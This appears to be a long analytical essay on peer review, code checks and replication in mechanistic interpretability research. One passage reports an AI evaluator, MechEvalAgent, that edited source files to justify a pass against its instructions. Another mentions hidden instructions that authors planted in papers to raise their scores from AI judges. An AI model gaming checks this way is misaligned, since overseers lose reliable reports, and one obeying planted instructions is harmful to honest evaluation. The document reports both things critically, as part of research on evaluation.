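The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was accepted for ICML in 2024, for NeurIPS (another large conference) in 2025, and for ICML again in July 2026. In their proposal for the third workshop, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno reported that the second had attracted more than 600 people. The organisers counted 143 submissions to the first workshop, 320 to the second and 801 to the third. They rejected 59 of the 801 before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated citations. The hall had room for only about 200 posters, so the organisers accepted other papers that met their standard as virtual posters, and a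 paper could miss a place in the hall even if reviewers found no flaw in it.

The publication status of papers accepted by the workshop also varies. The workshop is non-archival, so authors can publish the same paper elsewhere. In 2024 the organisers would not consider papers that a refereed conference or journal had already accepted (ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop). The 2026 call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), welcomed papers already accepted by ICML itself, papers under review at NeurIPS and unpublished work, so "ICML 2026 workshop" on a CV could refer to any of these.

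The organisers also ran a detector of AI-written text over the papers and reviews. The detector measures only style, so its results don't establish whether AI did the research. In 2026 it flagged at least some text in half the reviews and all the text in 17%. Twenty-four papers appeared mostly AI-written and had at least one review that looked AI-written and one that looked human-written. On average, the reviews that looked AI-written rated these papers 1.38 points higher than those that looked human-written. The sample is small, but the gap is a reason to ask whether a person or an AI wrote a favorable review. The final selection was more reassuring, since over 90% of spotlight papers had little or no flagged text.

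*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a refereed journal, has had similar trouble and introduced annual quotas after its single-author papers increased 13-fold in a year. The quota rises with co-authorship, from two papers a year for someone who always writes alone to nine for someone whose papers all have nine authors. Active reviewers and editors get double the allowance, which gives authors a reason to review. TMLR also attaches certifications to some papers, which are more specific than acceptance alone. A weekly digest, TMLR (2026), includes one for reproducibility.

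| Venue | Who checks the work before it appears | What outsiders can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Distill (closed to submissions) | An editor, then outside reviewers | Reviews of published articles and readers' objections |
| ICLR | Referees | Every submission and its reviews, including rejected papers |
| TMLR | Referees | The paper and any certification |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Reviewers whom the organisers recruit | Accepted papers, some of which a conference has also refereed |
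| arXiv | Volunteer moderators, for subject and scholarly form | The paper and its later versions |
| Anthropic's Circuits Updates | The team itself | The notes and any dated edits |
| Alignment Forum and LessWrong | No referees | The post and readers' comments |

### What open publication gains and loses

Open publication is fast, and it suits results that are useful but too small for a paper, such as several of Anthropic's notes. Distill's editors said that authors who self-publish do not have to fit a journal's scope and can choose a format that explains their work well.

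The same editors listed several benefits of journals. Referees can spare other researchers from papers that aren't worth reading, and they give junior researchers feedback that some could not get elsewhere. A journal can also push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, whereas the author of a blog post can ignore it. When reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, an unknown author may get a fairer hearing. A report on a large laboratory's website has the company's name at the top, while an unknown researcher's preprint appears among some 40,000 others that month. The editors doubted that journals do these things well, but a website offers most of these benefits only if its owner makes an effort.

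Self-publication was easier to defend in 2021, when the work of writing a paper kept the numbers down. According to Boboris, arXiv relied on this limit to spot people who submitted suspiciously often, but AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Readers now have to do more of the filtering themselves, which is hard even for experts. The organisers of the 2026 workshop often read an abstract three times and still could not identify its claim.

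The editors' argument also depended on who reads a paper. They estimated that for every paper on a subject like COVID-19, where the public has a strong interest in avoiding misinformation, there were thousands read only by the few researchers who would otherwise referee them, and who can judge the work for themselves. Many interpretability findings still have only such readers. But when a company cites a finding as a reason to release a model, the people who rely on it include regulators and customers who could not check an activation patching experiment. Such a finding is closer to the COVID-19 papers, so by the editors' reasoning it should get the concentrated review they wanted for important and controversial work.

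## What does peer review catch and miss in interpretability research?

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested the consistency of peer review by sending a sample of papers to two independent committees. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Interpretability papers pose further difficulties because much of their evidence is in code that referees rarely run, and more than one explanation can fit the same measurements.

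### How consistent are referees?

As chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge each one separately. They revisited the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated it as chairs in 2021 with about five times as many papers, and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The 2021 committees did not know that another committee was judging the same paper.

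| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if they had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. The 2021 figure slightly overstates how often they agreed, since 118 of the 882 papers count as agreements only because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on about 27% of the remaining papers.

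Many of the disagreements were about taste. The 2021 chairs asked senior committee members about the papers on which the committees had split, and 48% of the answers described a paper that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. The conference rejected four papers because of a fatal flaw even though one committee had accepted them, in one case for a spotlight, which is a mark of distinction. Papers normally go to a single committee, so whether these four were accepted would have depended on which one they got.

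After correcting for harsh and lenient referees, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other referees of the same paper did not share. They also compared the 2014 papers' scores with their citations seven years later. The scores had no detectable relation to citations among accepted papers, but lower scores went with fewer citations among rejected ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

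Citations measure influence, not correctness, so we can't use them to estimate how many accepted papers were wrong. We can't use agreement between committees either, because, as Cortes and Lawrence pointed out, two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. Neither experiment could detect an error that both committees missed, and some referees did not check closely. On the 2021 review form, the lowest three of the five confidence levels, including "fairly confident", stated that the referee had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

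Both experiments covered machine learning as a whole, and neither reported separate figures for interpretability. They are also getting old. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025 (2025 figure from Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *The Story is Not the Science*). Growth alone may not make decisions more arbitrary, since the 2021 results were no worse than those of 2014 even though submissions had increased more than fivefold. But the 2021 referees worked before chatbots could write reviews, and chatbots apparently wrote some of the reviews for the 2026 interpretability workshop.

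An AI-written review may be no worse than a hurried human one. Bai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4's comments on papers overlapped with human referees' comments about as much as the referees' comments overlapped with each other, though this is a low bar because referees disagree so much. Bai and colleagues also note that some authors have put hidden instructions in their papers to raise their scores from AI judges. A more basic limitation, which human referees share, is that an AI given only a paper's text can review only what the authors chose to write.

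### What turns up when someone runs the code

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that reads an interpretability study's report and also runs its code. They tried it on 30 research outputs. In ten, an AI agent had redone an established experiment. In another ten, an agent had worked on an open-ended question, such as which circuit is related to sarcasm. The remaining ten were human researchers' code repositories and the accompanying papers.

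The evaluator worked through a checklist of yes-or-no items in three areas:

- **Coherence:** do the evidence and the code support the claims, and did the researchers do what they had planned?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does a fresh attempt give the reported results?
- **Generalizability:** does the finding hold for new inputs or another model?

Three human experts answered the same items, one expert per output, and also ran the code, finding 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and flagged 51 others, mostly about reproducibility and generalizability. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item.

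Some of the failures could have misled a reader. One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The figures differed because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, which the human judge had missed. Another agent wrote that its results strongly supported the circuit it was testing, although by its own measure the circuit preserved −4.2% of the model's performance. The repository for a human-written paper on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two reported analyses, one using probes and one testing resistance to attack.

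MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the failures that the human judges found. In one study, a human judge noticed that an AI agent had reported a neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over the whole set of tasks, when the number came from a single translation task.

To test how much running the code mattered, Bai and colleagues made two weaker evaluators. One read only the final report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Average agreement with the human judges fell from above 80% to about 45%. But the judges had run the code themselves, so an evaluator that could not run it was likely to disagree with them. The fall is good evidence that many items on this checklist depend on running the code. It is weaker evidence about human referees, because no person in the study judged a paper by reading alone. The weaker evaluators also tended to report too many failures, whereas the usual worry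 about referees is that they miss problems.

These numbers warrant caution for several other reasons. AI agents wrote two thirds of the outputs, and their unsupervised work may contain more or different mistakes than papers people have prepared for publication. The three experts co-wrote the study, and they also rated MechEvalAgent's assessments, scoring their quality above 4.7 out of 5. The team ran the evaluator three times on each output and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, which can only increase the number of extra issues. In early trials the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so the team restricted its access to those files.

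Many of the failures were also ordinary software errors, such as missing packages, arrays of the wrong shape and a notebook that would not open because it lacked closing brackets. These errors make a finding harder to check but do not make it false, so the study does not show that 90% of interpretability findings are unsound. It does suggest that a referee who reads only the paper cannot tell whether the code works or does what the paper describes.

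Running the code takes a manageable amount of time. The human judges spent an average of 2.2 hours per output, about as long as referees spent on a manuscript in Haack's 1990 figures. Human-written repositories often took them more than 3.35 hours. MechEvalAgent took about one hour for those and usually less than 30 minutes for the rest.

### Two refereed explanations of the same network

In the best-known dispute in this field, two teams disagreed about how the same kind of small network worked. ICML accepted their papers in consecutive years. Both teams had shared their code, so working code would not have prevented the dispute.

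The network's task was to take two rearrangements of five objects in a row, *a* and *b*, and output the single rearrangement, *ab*, that combines them. There are 120 such rearrangements, and combining any two always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this set, with its rule for combining members, the group S₅. The network has a single hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test all of them, which makes it much easier to study than any commercial language model.

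Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(*a*), a square grid of numbers, to every rearrangement *a* so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network works in three steps:

1. It converts the inputs into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
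2. Its hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies ρ(*ab*) by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum, the trace, is largest when *c* = *ab*, because the two matrices then cancel to leave the identity matrix.

The evidence looked strong. The traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and keeping only that part of the outputs cut the network's error on test cases by 70%. The team also reported extracting ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer, and that removing the components their account relied on destroyed performance.

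Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons in the hidden layer took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset, a particular kind of subset of the group. For example, all the rearrangements that put a given object in a given position form a coset. A neuron adds a number from the first input to a number from the second, and typically the two cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's coset. There are 25 pairings of an object with a position, and a network can identify the answer from which of them hold, without multiplying any matrices.

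They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. For example, they proved that if the network were counting the cosets that *ab* and *c* share, the count would rise and fall with the trace. They also tested their predictions by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. The network's error fell when they replaced the hidden layer's usual function, which turns negative sums into zero, with one that makes them positive. The coset account explains this result, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

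Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that each team had seen part of a more detailed structure. The network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices permute. For one common representation of S₅, the set contains five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from such a set. Its values therefore come from a single representation, as the first team noticed, and are constant on cosets, as the second team noticed.

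This account fills gaps in both of the earlier ones. The matrix account did not explain the hidden layer's calculation. The coset account left out one set of parameters and did not determine the network's weights closely enough to explain why it gets the right answer. The new account also explains why networks in the first team's data learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs at least five vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

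Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to try to prove that the network is accurate. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network which follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far it scores the right answer above the others. The program then calculates how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised one's. If the margin is larger than the difference, the real network must also give the right answer. Of the 100 networks they tried, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45, in about a third of the time that testing every input took. For roughly half it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks turned out not to fit the explanation. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100, although the team acknowledged that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation.

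Referees probably could not have settled this disagreement. Those who read the first paper saw only one account. A careful referee might have asked how the hidden layer multiplies matrices, but the alternative came from a long investigation by people who had set out to build on the paper. The referees of the second paper could compare two accounts and had evidence from interventions, which researchers usually regard as better than correlations. But when Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that they knew did not fit the coset account, the results pointed in the same direction. A referee who had insisted on those tests would therefore have been reassured without good reason. Referees could have objected to the word "completely", which both teams used to describe how far they understood these networks.

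In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that peer review needs continuous public review alongside it. They say that methodological inconsistencies made the first two papers incomparable, which seems too harsh on the second team, who had deliberately reproduced the first team's set-up. Both teams overlooked the same structure, which nobody described until 20 months after the first preprint. The dispute was friendly. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

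### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Some errors are much easier to expose. One test, called a null baseline, runs the method on a network that has learned nothing. If the method produces an equally convincing finding there, the original finding is not evidence of what training taught the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. The paper proposed two tests. The first compares maps from a trained network with maps from a network of the same design with random parameters. The second compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot". A map that explains what the network has learned should change in both cases. The paper also showed that a simple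 edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, produces pictures that look a lot like saliency maps.

Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods gave similar maps whether the network had learned from real labels or random ones. According to a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, among others, did not depend on the model's parameters, yet such methods had done well on other measures of quality. A referee who looked at the maps or those measures would have had little reason to object.

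However, a null baseline can mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that results of the random-parameter test depend on the task and the images. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, even a good map may resemble an outline of the object. When the researchers built tasks with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, Guided Backpropagation passed the test. So failing one null baseline on one dataset is a reason to suspect a method, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless everywhere.

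Sparse autoencoders have had similar trouble. Researchers often score an autoencoder's features automatically. One language model describes a feature from passages where it is active, and the score depends on how well that description predicts where else the feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that features from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look interpretable even when its parameters are random. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title rightly emphasizes the scores, because a high score shows only that someone can describe when a feature is active.

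One reply to this result is that a random network still receives real text, and its random layers scramble the information about each word without destroying it. An autoencoder may therefore find patterns in the language, such as a feature for a particular word, although the network has learned nothing about them. On this view, the features are real but are weak evidence about the model's own computation. Another reply is to measure something other than descriptions, as Lindsey did in April 2024 by switching features off. Neither reply justifies a claim based only on automated scores. Researchers have continued to compare sparse autoencoders with random baselines, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

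*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general version of the argument. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "brain activity" that appeared to respond to them. They had tested many small regions of the brain without adjusting for the number of tests. If a researcher accepts any result that would occur by chance one time in twenty, a thousand tests on pure noise will produce about fifty false discoveries.

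Méloux and colleagues produced a similar effect with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all of its parameters with random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found many activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard statistical correction would remove these weak correlations. But a probe trained on the randomized model's activations also predicted the reviewer's opinion better than chance, and that result is harder to dismiss because a review's words reveal the reviewer's opinion.

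They therefore recommend comparing a probe with probes on random copies of the model, instead of with guessing. If *B* is the number of random copies and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the real model, then the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p* means that random copies rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In the test on film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a simple guess. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it is in the individual words, so a probe can find it even if the layers have contributed nothing.

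A third test gave more support to the original claim. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had reported that language models contain something like a map of the world, because a probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. Méloux and colleagues repeated one of these experiments on a small model, Pythia-160m. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the probe scored about 0.45 before the text had passed through any of the model's layers. When the layers had random parameters, the score fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The probe scored higher with the trained layers, and the difference was statistically clear in the last few. The model does learn some geography in its layers, but a large part of the probe's success comes from the numbers that the model stores for each word and feeds into the first layer.

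A null baseline cannot catch every problem of this kind. In another example from the same paper, parts A and B of a network each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who disables B finds that the network still works and may report A as the circuit. Another researcher disables A and reports B. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly and would easily beat a random network, but neither describes the whole mechanism. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 would reveal that the circuit containing only B is incomplete, because the real network outputs 1 and the circuit predicts 0. The right intervention is obvious in a network this small, but in a large one nobody knows in advance which to try. The backup heads in GPT-2's Mary-and-John circuit are a real case of parts that can stand in for one another.

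Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines and limits on how powerful a probe can be, are statistical remedies that the field has discovered one at a time. This is their answer to researchers who might say that each of these failures belongs to a particular method and that better methods will fix it. They do not ask for such tests in exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest ideas. This exception is sensible and would cover many short notes on laboratory websites, but it should stop applying once someone cites a note as evidence.

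### What refereeing adds

Referees are best placed to catch problems that are visible in the paper itself. A referee can notice without running any code that a probe has no null baseline, that the authors tested an explanation on one kind of sentence, or that they describe a partial account as complete. Answering such objections can take little compute. By the formula above, 20 random copies of a model are enough to bring *p* below 0.05, and Méloux and colleagues point out that some null baselines require only one run of the model.

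Peer review also gives authors a reason to respond to reviewers. Wu and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers for many suggestions that made the paper clearer, and credit two authors with work on the replies. Greater clarity is a modest benefit, but it matters because the paper is full of difficult algebra and other researchers can't test an explanation they don't understand.

Bai and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators check whether code runs and matches the reported results, while people judge novelty, importance and interpretation. Their results partly support this division, since the evaluator and the human judges each found problems that the other missed. Dividing review this way would not have resolved the dispute over rearrangements, where the code worked but the interpretation was incomplete. Independent researchers resolved it by redoing the work.

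A second set of referees would help catch errors that competent readers can find but often miss. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the chairs had a random tenth of the papers reviewed by two committees. This added only about 10% to the committees' total workload and kept four papers with fatal flaws out of the conference. Instead of choosing papers at random, a conference could spend the same effort on those that people outside the field are most likely to rely on.

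## What have replications of interpretability findings shown?

Researchers who repeat interpretability findings have often got similar measurements on other models but have not always agreed on what the measurements mean. The best-documented case is circuit tracing, a method that Anthropic published in March 2025 and several other groups have since rebuilt. Results have been more mixed for Anthropic's October 2025 report that its models sometimes notice when a researcher alters their activations. Anthropic has not released the models it studied for either publication, so outsiders have had to test the claims on other models.

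### Three ways to repeat a finding

Reproducing a finding means rerunning the original code and data to see whether the same numbers come out, while replicating it means testing the same claim with new code, new data or another model.

| Test | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code and data | The reported numbers do come from that code, which may still contain a mistake | The shared materials are incomplete, or the paper misreports the results |
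| Write new code for the same model | The result does not depend on a quirk of the original code | One team made an error, or the paper left out a detail that matters |
| Test another model | The finding is more general than the authors had shown | The finding is wrong, or it is true only of the original model |

A failure to replicate a finding on another model is the hardest result to interpret. If nobody could find the Mary-and-John circuit in a larger model, the account of GPT-2 small could still be right. A successful replication can also mislead, because two teams that use the same flawed measure may get the same wrong answer. For example, automated scores for sparse autoencoder features can be high across models, including models with random parameters.

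A replication may also fail because the replicators made a mistake. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a forum post with plans for a replication team, argues that a replication is as open to doubt as the original paper. It recommends that a team that can't reproduce a result ask the original researchers for help and look for the cause. If the team can't find the cause, it should publish what it tried and admit that the implications are unclear.

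### How circuit tracing works

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model usually has a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the neurons with a substitute that is easier to interpret and traced how its parts affect one another:

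1. They train the substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer it reads the activations that enter the block of neurons and learns to predict what comes out. Like a sparse autoencoder, it can use only a few features at a time. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one.
2. They swap the substitute in for the neurons and leave the attention heads alone. The result is a "replacement model".
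3. For a single prompt, they correct the replacement model until its output matches the original's exactly. To do this they add back whatever the substitute got wrong, as unlabelled error terms, and fix in advance which tokens the attention heads draw on.
4. They draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has strength *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the weight of the connection between them. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
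5. They prune the graph, typically removing about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. They test the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

On an 18-layer model that Anthropic used for development, the substitute with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Adding back the errors for a single prompt makes the outputs match on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that two models can give the same output by different mechanisms. The interventions in the last step are therefore important. Their results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. The graphs also do not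 explain why an attention head draws on one token instead of another.

In a companion paper, the team used the method to study ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one, the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that the model derived "Texas" as an internal step before producing "Austin", instead of relying on a memorised association between the two cities.

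### Rebuilding the method on small models

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint account of their attempts to rebuild circuit tracing. The researchers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, the nonprofit EleutherAI and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. They reported that the new versions had reproduced many of the original findings, though often with less interesting mechanisms because the models were much smaller.

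The Dallas example replicated well in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Features for Texas became active first and then features that promote the word "Austin", though the model also used shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, described interventions on this graph. When he suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the features for "capital" produced "Texas", and adding a feature for California produced "Sacramento". He called this strong evidence for the proposed steps, though not proof.

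The groups also checked Anthropic's claim that a transcoder works better if its features can contribute to later layers. The claim held for GPT-2 and a small Llama model from Meta, although the simpler design was not dramatically worse.

The attribution graphs did not recover a structure that earlier research had suggested, in which language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Instead, the graphs contained features that resembled entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a transcoder can "shatter" the geometry of a model's activations because it is trained to preserve information, not shape. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so one that shows how a model adds 57 and 39 may not show how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, error terms were too prevalent for anyone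 to trace the important circuits.

Some findings might come from the transcoder and not the model. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appeared to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The researchers could not tell whether models work this way or the transcoder had split one feature into several imperfect ones.

This was not an independent test. Ameisen and Lindsey, who led the original work, were also core contributors to the August account. Lin wrote that Anthropic had spent significant time helping other organisations, including his own, to implement the method properly. According to Anthropic, two of its research fellows built the main open library, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions. Anthropic's help made it less likely that a replication would fail through a simple misunderstanding,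 but it also means the replications don't show whether outsiders could have succeeded from the published description alone. The original authors did put their names to a frank list of the method's failures, which is some reassurance that they were not just defending it.

### A test on a mechanism researchers already knew

Researchers can check a new method by using it where they already know roughly what it should find. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a number above 11. They found that certain neurons together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

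In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained their own transcoder, with about 590,000 features, on GPT-2 small. They wrote their own code to build the graph and used Anthropic's software to display it. They picked the most influential features for a sentence with the starting year 1711, then tried about a hundred starting years and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible answer.

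The method found relevant features without the laborious experiments that Hanna's team had needed, and several of these features promoted larger numbers. However, the details differed from the known mechanism. The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711. The 14th most influential of 137 features promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons".

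It is hard to know how much these differences count against circuit tracing. Goodfire selected features from a single sentence, whereas Hanna's team combined results from many, so some of Goodfire's features may matter little in general. The sparsity penalty may also encourage narrow features that the model does not use. But Hanna's team gave only a partial account, so the transcoder could have found something they missed. Goodfire also hand-picked the features it presented, so we cannot tell from its examples what share of the features made sense.

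Goodfire's test was more independent than the joint account because it used its own transcoder and code, although Goodfire researchers also contributed to the joint account.

### The same case study with ordinary neurons

The most independent test came from researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Stanford University, none of whom were authors of Anthropic's papers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Dallas case study in Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of using a transcoder, they traced the model's own neurons, which most researchers had considered too hard to interpret. Referees reviewed the replication for ICML, which accepted it, but no journal had refereed the original study.

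The team found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer "Austin". A language model had written a description of each neuron, and the team selected 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's categories, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". The researchers then strengthened, weakened or reversed each group. For five of the six, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. Changing the sixth group, the one for the general idea of a state, did not affect the top answer.

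They also tried a larger set of 50 questions about state capitals. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. This is stronger evidence than the Dallas graph alone, because the same neuron had a similar effect on many prompts.

The six matching groups are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team knew Anthropic's categories when it chose the 23 neurons, and people find patterns more easily when they know what to look for. The team also removed 12 neurons from its circuits by hand and chose the strength of each group's intervention from a range of values. A harder test would have been to have someone who had not read Anthropic's paper sort all 257 neurons. Still, the team found a similar mechanism in another model, with different units and different code, and the results of most interventions were consistent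 with it.

The study gives less support to the idea that researchers need transcoders or similar tools. On a test of subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neurons were about as small and accurate as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, after the model had mixed their activations together. Measuring them before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed most of the remaining gap.

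Ameisen and colleagues wrote in their original paper that ordinary neurons could still give useful insights. But Arora's team points out that Ameisen's team did not report the most direct comparison, which was to run the same tracing method on neurons. A referee could have asked for this comparison in 2025.

### Can models notice an injected thought?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in October 2025 that Claude models have a limited and unreliable ability to recognise their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he recorded a model's activations for a text involving a concept and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. In one example the concept came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus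 4.1 answered that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the commercial models he tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials. He stressed that the model often reported an injection at the start of its answer, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. He acknowledged that he had not directly shown that the model represents its own state rather than just being pushed towards certain words.

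Nobody outside Anthropic can inject anything into Claude, so others have tried the experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more, in nearly 88,000 trials. Both models often reported an injection, at a rate that depended heavily on the layer, but they named the right concept much less often:

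| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, lowest to highest layer average | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Also named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms with no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These percentages leave out garbled and irrelevant answers. There were also few trials without an injection. If a model gives no false alarms in 30 trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

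When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Correct answers tended to come later in the response than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, Qwen still reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is. On this view, they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to say the word.

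Even the weaker claim depends on the choice of layer. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injection into *another* model, which it had no means of detecting, as when asked about itself. The researchers therefore concentrated on layers where it answered "yes" more often about itself. At one of these layers, it still said 29% of the time that it felt it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so the effect survived these controls, but a "yes" alone is weak evidence. Lederman and Mahowald interpreted the question about another model differently in an earlier version of their paper, but later decided that their analysis was incomplete.

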